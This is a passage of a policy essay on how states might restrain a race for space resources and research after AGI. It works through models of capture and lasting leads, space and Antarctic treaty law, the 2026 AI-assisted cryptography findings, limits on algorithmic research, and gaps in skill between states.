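Leaving the Sun's energy open to capture would also weaken the ban on settling other stars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes, about one for every galaxy within reach, to 99 percent of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. Humanity would need about nine million years to use that much energy at its present rate. A state that controlled most of the Sun's energy could therefore break the ban suddenly, and nobody could overtake its probes.

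### How capture makes a lead permanent

In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson considers two ways that states might divide new resources. They might capture resources in proportion to their output, so that a state with 60 percent of world output would take 60 percent. Its share would not increase, but a lead that might have faded would become permanent. Alternatively, the first state to arrive might take most of what was available, which would enlarge the lead as well as make it permanent. Davidson asks whether a state with 60 percent of output could take more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources, but leaves the question open.

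Suppose better technology has given a state 60 percent of world output, although it controls only 25 percent of Earth's resources. Once rivals have copied the technology, output depends only on resources, and the state's share falls back to 25 percent. Now suppose that before this happens, states capture new resources equal to N times Earth's, and the leader takes a fraction f of them. Its long-run share is then

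(0.25 + fN) / (1 + N).

| New resources compared with Earth's | Leader's final share if it captures 60% | Leader's final share if it captures 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% |
| Equal | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| 10 times | 57% | 84% |
| 100 times | 60% | 89% |

If the leading state captures only its proportional share, resources ten times Earth's, a tiny fraction of what the Sun offers, are enough to preserve nearly all of its lead. If the leading state captures 90 percent of those resources instead, it ends up with about five times the output of everyone else combined.

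Whether a state with 60 percent of output could take 90 percent of the resources depends largely on its head start. Suppose machines in space build more machines at the same rate for every state, and the leader, in line with its output, initially invests 1.5 times as much as all its rivals together. If it starts h doublings earlier, it will hold 1.5 × 2^h times as much as they do when the resources run out. A head start of 2.6 doublings gives it 90 percent, and six doublings give it 99 percent. Davidson estimates that physical capital might double about once a year after AGI. At that pace, the leader could take 90 percent by starting two years and seven months before its rivals. If machines doubled every seven years, as in an economy growing at 10 percent a year, it would need a head start of about 18 years.

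Even a weaker advantage could compound over several rounds. If two states captured new resources in proportion to the square of their output, a state with 60 percent of output would take 69 percent of the resources in the first round. If each round added far more than everything the states already held, and output adjusted between rounds, the leader's share would rise to 84 percent after the second round and 96 percent after the third. Proportional capture is a special case, because any lasting advantage to size will eventually concentrate ownership.

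*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a physical reason to expect such an advantage. Anyone launching from Earth has to overcome its gravity, while a state with industry in space already holds the high ground. The paper's historical precedent is Russia, which used better military technology to expand from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s into an empire by 1900, and still owes much of its power to the land it took. But whereas Russia took inhabited land by force, a state could capture sunlight without making anyone else poorer in absolute terms, so its rivals would have less obvious grounds for attacking it.

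Other countries would still have a strong reason to fight before the leader captured these resources. On the crude assumption that a side's chance of winning a war equals its share of world output, the rest of the world's chance falls from 40 to 10 percent when the leader's share rises from 60 to 90 percent. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize. Even on the bargaining terms most favourable to peace, the others would prefer to fight if they discounted the future at 5 percent a year and the shift took only a year. If they discounted it at a tenth of a percent a year, they would prefer to fight even if the shift took up to 57 years. Davidson suggests that the leader might avoid war by credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, but they could not enforce that promise once the leader had captured the resources. To fight, the rest of the world would also have to act together,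 which may be harder than noticing the danger.

### Whether trade would undo a seizure

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill worries that the country or company that grabs space resources first will keep them, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". Goldstein and Salib think this rule might work rather well. They expect trade to redistribute the resources and hoarding to encourage the development of substitutes, as in oil and steel. They favour clear property rights in medium-sized bundles, because common ownership weakens the incentive to use resources and very fragmented ownership makes deals hard to arrange. But a race in which one state took 90 percent would not produce such bundles, so getting them would require a limit on how much each state could seize.

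Their evidence also comes from companies, which usually hold assets to make money, whereas a state may hold them to stay ahead of its rivals. Suppose a state controls nine-tenths of world output, and its rivals could use one of its asteroids well enough to add 10 units to the total. If the state cared only about wealth, it would sell for any price above what the asteroid was worth to it, even if the rivals kept 9 of the 10 units. If it wanted to keep its relative power, it would demand at least 9 units. The rivals might agree, since one unit is better than none. The trade would then put the asteroid to better use and make both sides richer, while the owner remained nine times as strong as its rivals. The owner could also lease the asteroid and keep the power to take it back.

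States sometimes sell territory. France sold Louisiana to the United States in 1803, and Russia sold Alaska in 1867, but both sellers doubted they could hold the land against Britain. A state that dominated the solar system would have much less reason to sell.

Substitutes also take time to develop. China produced about 97 percent of the world's rare earths in 2010, when a dispute with Japan alarmed its customers. New mines elsewhere have since reduced that share to roughly 70 percent, as Goldstein and Salib would predict, but China still refines most of the world's supply. Sunlight in space would be harder to replace than rare earths, and a freeze on technology would rule out many of the inventions that might replace it. Even if rivals on Earth already had cheap fusion power, waste heat would limit how much they could use. By the standard formula for a planet's temperature, using about 600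 times as much energy as today would release heat equal to a tenth of the sunlight Earth absorbs and warm the planet by about 6°C. The Sun's total output is about 20 trillion times today's energy use.

Goldstein and Salib are probably right that a first owner would not use everything it seized. This addresses the worry about waste well, but it does little to reassure a rival whose security depends on who controls the supply.

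### What space law forbids

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that other countries would be more likely to stop an exclusive grab in time if it clearly broke international law. Existing law is not that clear. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means" (United Nations, 2002). But Article I lets every state use space, and under Article VIII a state keeps ownership of whatever it builds on a celestial body. A state that builds a mine therefore owns the mine but not the ground beneath it, and in practice nobody else can dig in the same place.

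The treaty also gives other states few ways to object. Under Article IX, a state that fears harmful interference from another's project may ask for consultations, but it has no veto. Article XII opens stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties that give reasonable notice and offer the same access in return. It does not mention free-floating installations in space, where a state would probably put most of its solar collectors. Article XVI lets any party leave on one year's notice. A state could therefore build a dominant position while complying with the treaty, then withdraw and claim sovereignty over what it occupied.

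Most of the legal dispute concerns material that somebody has already extracted. Supporters of ownership often compare mining with fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. *Resource Extraction in Outer Space* makes a similar comparison with the right of capture in mining law, which gives a resource to whoever first takes physical control of it. Its example is TransAstra, which won a NASA contract in 2023 for an inflatable device to enclose objects in space. Su (2022), in *Legal status of abiotic resources in outer space*, argues that the ban on appropriation does not extend to exploiting non-living resources such as ice and minerals. The comparison with fishing has an obvious weakness because fish reproduce, while a miner who removed all the ice from a lunar crater would leave it almost worthless without ever owning it.

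National governments have passed their own space mining laws without waiting for international agreement. The United States legalised commercial extraction in 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws, although ESIL describes the legality of space mining as highly controversial among states and experts. Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* discusses Italy's space law of June 2025 as part of a newer wave of national space laws. In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, Brian Israel thinks the American act matters less for its content than as a sign of change in who makes space law and how. If each country writes its own rules, the countries that can reach the resources will largely decide what counts as permitted use.

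The UN's committee on outer space put the subject on its agenda in 2021 and set up a working group. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed (July 2025), lists several provisions on which members had no common understanding, including one stating that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" and another letting states declare temporary safety zones around their mining sites. Members still had not agreed on the extraction clause that October, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). In April 2026 the chair told delegates that the group was working toward consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' transcript of *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee,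 65th session*. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that a consolidated draft followed in September, with six meetings planned before the next session in April 2027.

These principles will not be binding, and they may leave out solar energy, the most important resource. The July 2025 draft defined space resources as recoverable materials such as minerals, water and gases. Members had yet to agree on bracketed text that would exclude satellite orbits and solar energy. If they kept that exclusion, the principles would not cover even a solar collector array larger than Earth. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by treating natural resources throughout the solar system as the common heritage of mankind, but China, Russia and the United States have never joined it.

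### Antarctica's suspended claims

Antarctica is the best example of states suspending their claims while leaving territory open to research. By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway had each claimed part of the continent, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own. These nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959.

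Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty freezes the dispute over territorial claims without resolving it. A state that signs neither gives up an earlier claim nor accepts anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing a state does can strengthen or weaken a claim. A station built during that time therefore has no effect on a state's legal claim, which removes one reason to race for territory.

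The treaty guarantees freedom of scientific investigation and requires its members to share their plans and results. They may not build military bases, test weapons or set off nuclear explosions, though their armed forces may support research. A protocol signed in 1991 added a ban on all mineral activities except scientific research. This exception can be hard to apply because the same survey may be useful to both a geologist and an oil company. In 2024 a British parliamentary committee heard evidence that Russian seismic surveys in the Weddell Sea, which Russia describes as science, looked like prospecting.

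Research stations have also given states a political foothold in Antarctica. A country that joined the Antarctic Treaty after the original signatories can vote at its meetings only while it does substantial research there, and the treaty lists setting up a station as one way to qualify. China joined in 1983, opened its first station in February 1985 and gained a vote that October. The Netherlands gained a vote in 1990 while working from another country's base, so a country doesn't need its own station to qualify. Three of China's five stations are now in the sector that Australia claims. The United States has kept a station since the 1950s at the South Pole, where most of the claimed sectors meet.

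Argentina and Chile sent families to live at their Antarctic bases, although research did not require it. In 1978 Emilio Palma was born at Argentina's Esperanza base, the first person known to have been born on the continent. The two governments evidently thought that a settled presence might help them if the Antarctic Treaty ever ended, even though Article IV denied such a presence any legal effect.

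Still, the treaty has worked well. No state has fought over Antarctica since 1959, and Argentina and Britain both remained in the treaty when they went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982. The treaty has held partly because Antarctic stations consume money and fuel from home and produce little power in return. A solar plant in space would produce much more power, and a state could use it without legal title. Copying Article IV would therefore do little to prevent a seizure.

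The mining ban is a better model, since states adopted it before anyone could mine Antarctica profitably. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 any voting member can call a conference to review it. Even then, the ban would stay until a binding system for regulating mining was in force. But the fifty years before members can call a review would be a small part of a pause lasting centuries.

### Where use becomes capture

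A restraint agreement could define capture by whether an activity keeps others out. Near the Moon's south pole, a few ridges receive sunlight almost all the time. A telescope that needs dust-free surroundings could keep everyone else off one of these ridges for decades, on purely scientific grounds and without claiming ownership. A mine on one of a million asteroids would exclude others from very little. Small facilities in scarce places may therefore need stricter rules than large ones elsewhere.

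This test misses facilities that reproduce. An array the size of Ireland would use about a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's output and leave plenty for everybody else. But if it powered factories that built more arrays, the arrays would use all of the Sun's output after 42 doublings. That would take 42 years at one doubling a year, or about 290 years at one every seven years, which is still within the centuries that Ord has in mind. An agreement could allow stations and mines of fixed capacity but forbid states to use what they produce in space to expand there beyond a ceiling.

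States would accept a ceiling more readily if they could wait without losing their place. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reserves a position in geostationary orbit for each member country for certain satellite services, whether or not that country can launch anything. Reserving sunlight in the same way would remove much of the reason to hurry. Agreeing on the shares would be difficult, because allocating them by population would reward states for copying digital citizens, while using output instead would make existing leads permanent.

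MacAskill suggests that restrictions could also take effect automatically, for example once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. If industry in space then doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same size, it would match Earth's in less than seven years. States would need to settle the shares and the penalties before the threshold was reached, because negotiating them afterward could take too long. The UN talks will have taken almost seven years if they produce their non-binding principles in 2027.

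## Research the agreement allows

Governments cannot ban all research during a deliberative pause, because the purpose of the pause is to find out what is worth doing. Philosophers would have to argue about what makes a life good, and social scientists would have to study how different societies turn out. Some of the questions concern physics and engineering. For instance, before dividing the galaxies, states would want to know whether a settled star system could defend itself against its neighbours, and anyone who worked that out in detail would also learn a lot about how to attack one.

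States would also have practical reasons to continue research. Diseases evolve, AI systems fail in unexpected ways, and inspectors need better methods as cheats improve theirs. Once AI systems can do research, a total ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, because a data centre running AI systems that do mathematics looks much like one running AI systems that do accounting.

How much a discovery shifts economic power depends largely on how long its discoverer can keep it secret. Suppose two equal economies with reproducible labour save a quarter of their output and, as in the earlier example, grow by 7.5 percent a year. If mathematicians in one of them find a scheduling method that lets the same machines produce a tenth more, its growth rises to 8.75 percent. Once the rival learns the method, the growth rates are equal again, but the first state keeps the extra machines it built in the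 meantime. If the secret lasted T years, the first state's capital stock is then exp(0.0125T) times its rival's.

| Years the method stays secret | Discoverer's lasting lead in capital |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 249% |

Military advantages can arrive much sooner. A state that can read its enemy's messages doesn't have to wait for its factories to multiply.

### Philosophy, social science and medicine

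Moral philosophy is probably the safest kind of research to allow, because a government gains little by keeping an argument secret. But a published argument can still affect states unevenly. If philosophers made a good case for caring more about the distant future, only the states it convinced would save more and grow faster.

Social science affects state power more directly. In 1994 the United States began selling radio licences through auctions designed by economists, which raised billions of dollars. The design was hard to keep secret because bidders had to know the rules, so other countries soon held similar auctions. Research on persuasion would be easier to exploit in secret. A government that learned how to change foreign citizens' minds reliably could win concessions without fighting, but it would lose this advantage if those citizens learned to recognise the technique. The advantage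 might matter more than military strength during a pause whose outcome depends on what people come to believe.

Most medical research would have little effect on the balance of power. Healthier workers add little to output when machines do nearly all the work, and states have a selfish reason to share treatments for diseases that cross borders. Research on dangerous germs is an exception, because designing vaccines and designing biological weapons both require knowing how a disease spreads and evades immunity. A state that had secretly vaccinated its population could also use the disease as a weapon at less risk to itself.

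The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 permits protective research for good reason. But the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites this programme as a warning about agreements without effective verification.

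Medicine could also change who does a state's intellectual work, by making people more intelligent or helping scientists upload human minds. Carlsmith considers using a pause in AI development to enhance human intelligence, and expects any method that alters biological brains to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the method and create the enhanced people, who would then need time to do their own work. That delay would matter less in a pause of centuries than in a race to build AI. Research on brain disease might also help scientists create uploads. Carlsmith thinks reliable uploads are still quite far off, but cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on the problem directly. A state that assigned a million AI researchers to neuroscience might therefore be the first to have uploads, which it could copy, even if its original aim was to cure dementia.

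### Mathematics and the cryptography case of 2026

Encryption connects pure mathematics to war, even though mathematics seems further from war than medicine does. Pimpale (2026) explains in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that the public-key encryption that keeps messages and web browsing private rests on shaky mathematical assumptions. Roughly, people trust it because nobody has found a fast method for solving certain problems, but nobody has proved that there isn't one. A mathematician who found such a method could give an intelligence agency access to everything those problems protect.

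This kind of access can last for decades if the victims don't know about it. From 1970, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to more than a hundred countries. The customers didn't learn the full story until 2020.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model, one on a proposed digital signature scheme and the other on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped designers without exposing anyone's messages.

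Later findings were more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods that should withstand quantum computers. They reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact discovery dates, and they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

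The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, reportedly wanted the research itself to stop. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The joint statement announces no such pause. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The NSA was also considering security clearances for AI industry workers who do sensitive cryptography work, and a requirement that the agency see significant code-breaking results first.

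One country was therefore trying to restrict research in a branch of mathematics on its own. One of the sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese researchers kept working, Anthropic may have lost about two-thirds of its lead in this field. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless thinks the government is right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results.

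The joint statement gives Soghoian's view some support, since two companies made discoveries of this kind separately within a few months. But both were American and had similar technology, and they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. A foreign laboratory might have needed much longer.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) supports telling governments and other researchers about dangerous results in an orderly way, so that defenders have time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research, because encryption earns trust by surviving attempts to break it and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers without such a company would agree with her.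 The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought in July that AI had become good at code-breaking at an ideal time, because the world was already choosing new encryption methods and could test them before relying on them.

Goldwasser's argument works best where defenders can replace whatever attackers break. Replacements for the weakened cryptography already existed, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved their target for switching their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. A state that had found the weaknesses and kept them secret might have used those extra years to read its rivals' messages. Switching promptly still does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, so the state with the largest archive still gains something. Her argument is much weaker for germs, because defenders cannot update billions of people's immune systems the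 way they update software.

If a state secretly gained a code-breaking advantage, its rival wouldn't know it had become weaker and so would have no reason to start a preventive war. But war could still break out if the rival refused a settlement it would have accepted had it known, much as Russia did before Japan attacked in 1904.

### Safety and verification research

AI safety research tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable, which also makes them more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began largely as safety research and then helped turn language models into commercial products. During a deliberative pause, a general who trusted an AI system could give it more weapons to command. Researchers who learned to detect hidden faults in their own systems might also learn to exploit the same faults in a rival's.

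States would have a better reason to share safety results than to share most military secrets. If a rival's AI system could cause a disaster that spread across borders, a state would protect itself by helping the rival control that system. Carlsmith warns that sharing safety work can also reveal how a system works, though he thinks this is more manageable than the leaks that would occur if an international body had to approve new AI systems.

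Nobody has found a precise way to separate the two kinds of research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for limiting how much computing AI companies use to make their models more capable. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to identify exactly which work will make models more capable. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss something that speeds up AI, and they treat activities that need little computing as negligible. Ignoring those activities is sensible for slowing today's companies, but it would leave a state free to do a great deal of mathematics and theory, where a short proof can matter more than a year of experiments.

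Verification research is even more closely tied to war. A sensor that helps an inspector find a hidden missile or data centre can also help a bomber find it. If every state has the sensor, those with the best hiding places gain most. If only one state has it, that state may be able to destroy its rivals' weapons in a first strike. Research on deceiving inspectors can likewise help both inspectors and cheats, because both benefit from knowing which tricks work.

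Code-breaking could undermine verification. Remote monitoring equipment typically attaches a digital signature to its readings so inspectors can tell whether anyone has altered them. A state that secretly knew how to forge these signatures could report that its factories were idle while running them. An agreement that relied on remote monitoring would therefore need people to keep trying to break its cryptography.

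### Progress that needs no new hardware

Safety researchers and mathematicians may discover ways to get more from the computers that states already have. Current measurements suggest that such gains have been large, although each tracks something different and none isolates the gains perfectly.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), judges that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth of AI capabilities. Such algorithms get the same performance from less computation, or better performance from the same amount. Kaplan notes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it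 to test their ideas.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analyses 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 and tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI used, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the scale uses natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

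Better algorithms may explain only part of that acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once and began using computing capacity that had been unused. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation. If this is right, the steep part of the curve reflects both delayed research and larger training runs, so it is weak evidence of how fast algorithms would improve on fixed hardware.

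Kaplan points out that loss also does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on levels of loss they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A state that accepted such a limit could keep its models' loss constant and improve them through reinforcement learning instead.

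### Why restricting algorithmic research is so hard

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for restricting this kind of progress. In addition to limiting computing, the draft treaty would prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The second category might include a method for training powerful AI on ordinary computers that inspectors do not track. The prohibitions would cover some machine learning research and could expand later. Countries would enforce them through their own laws and check one another's compliance by interviewing researchers, listening to whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the coalition. They acknowledge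 that inspections could leak sensitive information.

The proposed treaty is meant to take effect before AI can automate AI research. A deliberative pause would begin after AI has that ability, so interviews and whistleblowers would be less useful. A human engineer with doubts can talk to an inspector or flee abroad, but a government could run the same project with AI researchers designed to keep secrets, on computers it had declared for medical work.

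Carlsmith thinks a government could restrict algorithmic research fairly well within its own borders, since governments already prohibit some research on chemical and biological weapons and the threat of prosecution deters most people. Checking another state's compliance would be harder. New chip factories and data centres are large and expensive, while a small team with a modest number of computers might develop a better algorithm. Researchers still need many chips for their experiments, which makes secret work easier to detect, but Carlsmith sees no easy way for the United States or China to be confident that the other had no secret programme. He also thinks the surveillance needed to rule out every secret project would itself be frightening.

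His arithmetic uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the leader stops and a rival with a fraction f of the leader's computing continues, the rival catches up after log₂(1/f) halvings.

| Rival's computing compared with the leader's | Halving every 5 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 14 months |
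|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause because fewer people would work on it, with less computing for experiments, although automated research could have the opposite effect. Slower progress would not help much over centuries, since even at a tenth of the central speed, a rival with 1 percent of the leader's computing would catch up in about 44 years. A limit to how efficient algorithms can become might help. Nobody knows how much improvement is still possible, but states with AGI may already have found most of the easy gains. If only a tenfold gain remained, the rival with 1 percent could never catch up through better algorithms.

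Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably prevent dangerous AI development for at least a few years, mainly by controlling computing power and tightening the limits as algorithms improved. He considers algorithmic progress a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades. Distrust would make the obstacle worse, because states that couldn't tell whether their rivals had stopped might continue the research in secret, even if they all feared where it would lead.

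### Topic bans, publication and joint research

A ban on certain topics is easiest to enforce when the work needs distinctive facilities, such as high-containment laboratories or weapons test sites. For other work, the most serious problem with a ban is that it rewards whoever breaks it. A secret discovery is likely to stay secret longer if everyone else has stopped looking. A ban that increased T from 10 years to 50 would raise the cheat's lasting lead in the first table from 13 to 87 percent. A ban on code-breaking would be especially counterproductive, because honest states would have to rely on encryption that only cheats were testing.

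Governments would also struggle to choose which research topics to restrict. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory, and governments listing dangerous subjects at the time would almost certainly have left it out. By the late 1970s it was the basis of a major system of public-key encryption, and in the 1990s the American government tried and failed to control the spread of strong encryption software.

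A rule requiring states to publish their results would instead make T as short as possible. Richer states would still have more machines on which to use a published method, but they could no longer gain an advantage just by knowing it. However, the results that affect power most are often the most dangerous to publish. If Anthropic and OpenAI had released full details of the weaknesses they found, criminals and hostile governments could have used them before most organisations had switched to new encryption. But any exemption for dangerous results would give governments an excuse to hide whatever they found useful.

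An inspector who sees a secret result could confirm that it exists without revealing it. METR tried something similar when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose which important findings depended on redacted evidence. But METR does not compete with Anthropic, and a government would be much less willing to show its best secrets to inspectors from a rival state.

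Delayed publication might be the best compromise. States could keep a dangerous result secret for, say, two years while defenders prepared, which would limit the lasting lead in the scheduling example to 2.5 percent. But someone would have to hold the results until then. The NSA reportedly wants to see important code-breaking discoveries first, and few other governments would trust it with theirs. An international office would have to employ people from rival states, who might leak the results. Carlsmith describes the same difficulty with international approval of new AI systems, where the United States would assume that any secret it submitted had reached China.

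Joint research would avoid the delay, because scientists from every member state would learn the results together. It would suit verification particularly well, since each side has to trust the equipment and is more likely to trust something it helped to build. One encouraging precedent is the physics laboratory CERN, which France, Britain and West Germany helped to found in 1954, nine years after the Second World War. But particle physics has given CERN's members little that they could use against one another, and joint research on code-breaking or AI would give them more.

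The greatest danger of a joint laboratory is that it could become more powerful than any of its members. Carlsmith notes that within a country, a regulator can approve aeroplanes or medicines without making them. Great powers have no neutral body to do this for them, so the organisation that approves AI research may also end up controlling the resulting systems. A state that dominated its staff or hosted its computers would then be strongly tempted to take it over.

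Members could guard against a takeover by dividing the work among several countries and giving each a full copy of the results, but that would make theft easier. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company created by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took its centrifuge designs home, and they helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons.

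## Unequal skill in using the same technology

Even if a restraint agreement froze technology and made every state publish its discoveries, some governments would get more out of the same machines than others. They might install the machines sooner, organise the work better, build the power stations and ports the machines need, waste less energy, or improve through practice. Pakistan, for example, used centrifuges to enrich uranium for nuclear bombs. A. Q. Khan later sold Libya designs and parts for much the same technology, but Libya never managed to build a working enrichment plant.

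Any of these would make one state richer than another, but they endanger the balance of power much more if they also make that state grow faster, year after year.

### From a fixed lead to faster growth

Suppose one state always gets 10 percent more output than its rival from the same machines and workers. If people still do essential work, both economies eventually stop growing, and the more skilled state ends up about 15 percent richer. If energy limits output and both have equal shares of it, the lead is 10 percent. But if machines can build more machines, the more skilled state uses its extra output to build extra machines every year. It then grows at 8.75 percent a year and its rival at 7.5 percent, as in the example of the secret scheduling method.

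The rival may learn, of course. The last column of the table assumes that it halves the skill gap every 25 years.

| What limits growth | Output lead if the skill gap never closes | Final output lead if the skill gap halves every 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed human labour | 15% | None |
| Only the number of machines | 284% after a century, and rising | 57% |
| Equal, fixed shares of energy | 10% | None |

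So where machines build machines, a skill gap that eventually disappears still leaves a lasting lead, just as a leaked secret does.

Learning by doing, or improvement that comes from using a technology rather than from separate research, could open gaps in skill between states even under a strict freeze. A steelworks at Horndal in Sweden went 15 years without new investment, yet its output per hour of work rose by almost 2 percent a year. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the case famous in 1962. Countries under a freeze would be in roughly the same position, able to get better at using the technology they already have.

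In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that each doubling of the number of aircraft a factory had ever built cut the labour needed for the next one by about a fifth. This means that productivity is proportional to total past production raised to the power 0.32. Suppose two states make robots at the same steady pace, but one started ten years earlier. When the later state has one year of experience, the earlier one is 2.2 times as productive. The advantage falls to 25 percent when the later state has ten years of experience, and to 3 percent when it has a century. If production in both states instead grows by 10 percent a year, the earlier state always has about 2.7 times as much experience and stays 38 percent more productive. That advantage could also speed up its growth, much like the loop between deployment and learning in Sytsma's simulations.

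Robots would also change who can use the experience. A skilled steelworker takes decades to train and may never explain what he knows. Because a robot's experience is stored in a file, its owner can copy it to every other robot overnight, but a spy can also copy it.

### Copying a frontier that stands still

Davidson regards the spread of technology between countries as the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. According to Forethought's essay, the leading country has to do the hard work of discovery, while the countries behind it can copy. Japan and China, for example, grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology.

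A freeze should make copying easier, because the frontier stops advancing. Economists often find that countries close about 2 percent of an income gap each year, after allowing for differences in policies and institutions. A follower that catches up at this rate while the frontier advances by 2 percent a year can't narrow the gap below 2.7-fold. If the frontier then stops, the gap falls to 1.6-fold after 35 years and to about 1.15-fold after a century.

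Davidson doubts that a leader could easily prevent this. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, a published graph of how performance rose with computation made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Customers who buy access to an AI model can train their own models on its answers. Foreign engineers can take apart any chip or robot they can buy. To stop all this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make, and accept a smaller economy in return for a larger share of the world economy.

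AI might also spread know-how abroad by itself. Suppose the United States leads in AGI. The thinking its AI systems supply is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Davidson therefore expects American AI systems to teach workers in, say, Germany to build robots with German machines. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. American companies might still own the factories, or tell their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything. American ownership would make Germans poorer, but it would matter less in a war, since a government can seize a factory on its own soil.

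The best reason to expect smaller skill gaps after AGI than before it is probably that an AI system that runs a cotton mill well can run a second one abroad. In 1910, by contrast, whatever made some mill workers more productive than others was hard to export. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark, one cotton-mill worker in New England did as much work as nearly six in India or Japan, and neither technology nor management explained the difference.

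The proviso about policies and institutions matters, though. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Japan's income per head rose from about a fifth of the American level in 1950 to about 85 percent in 1991. It then fell relative to the American level, even though Japanese companies could still buy or copy nearly everything American ones used.

### How a fixed delay becomes a growing gap

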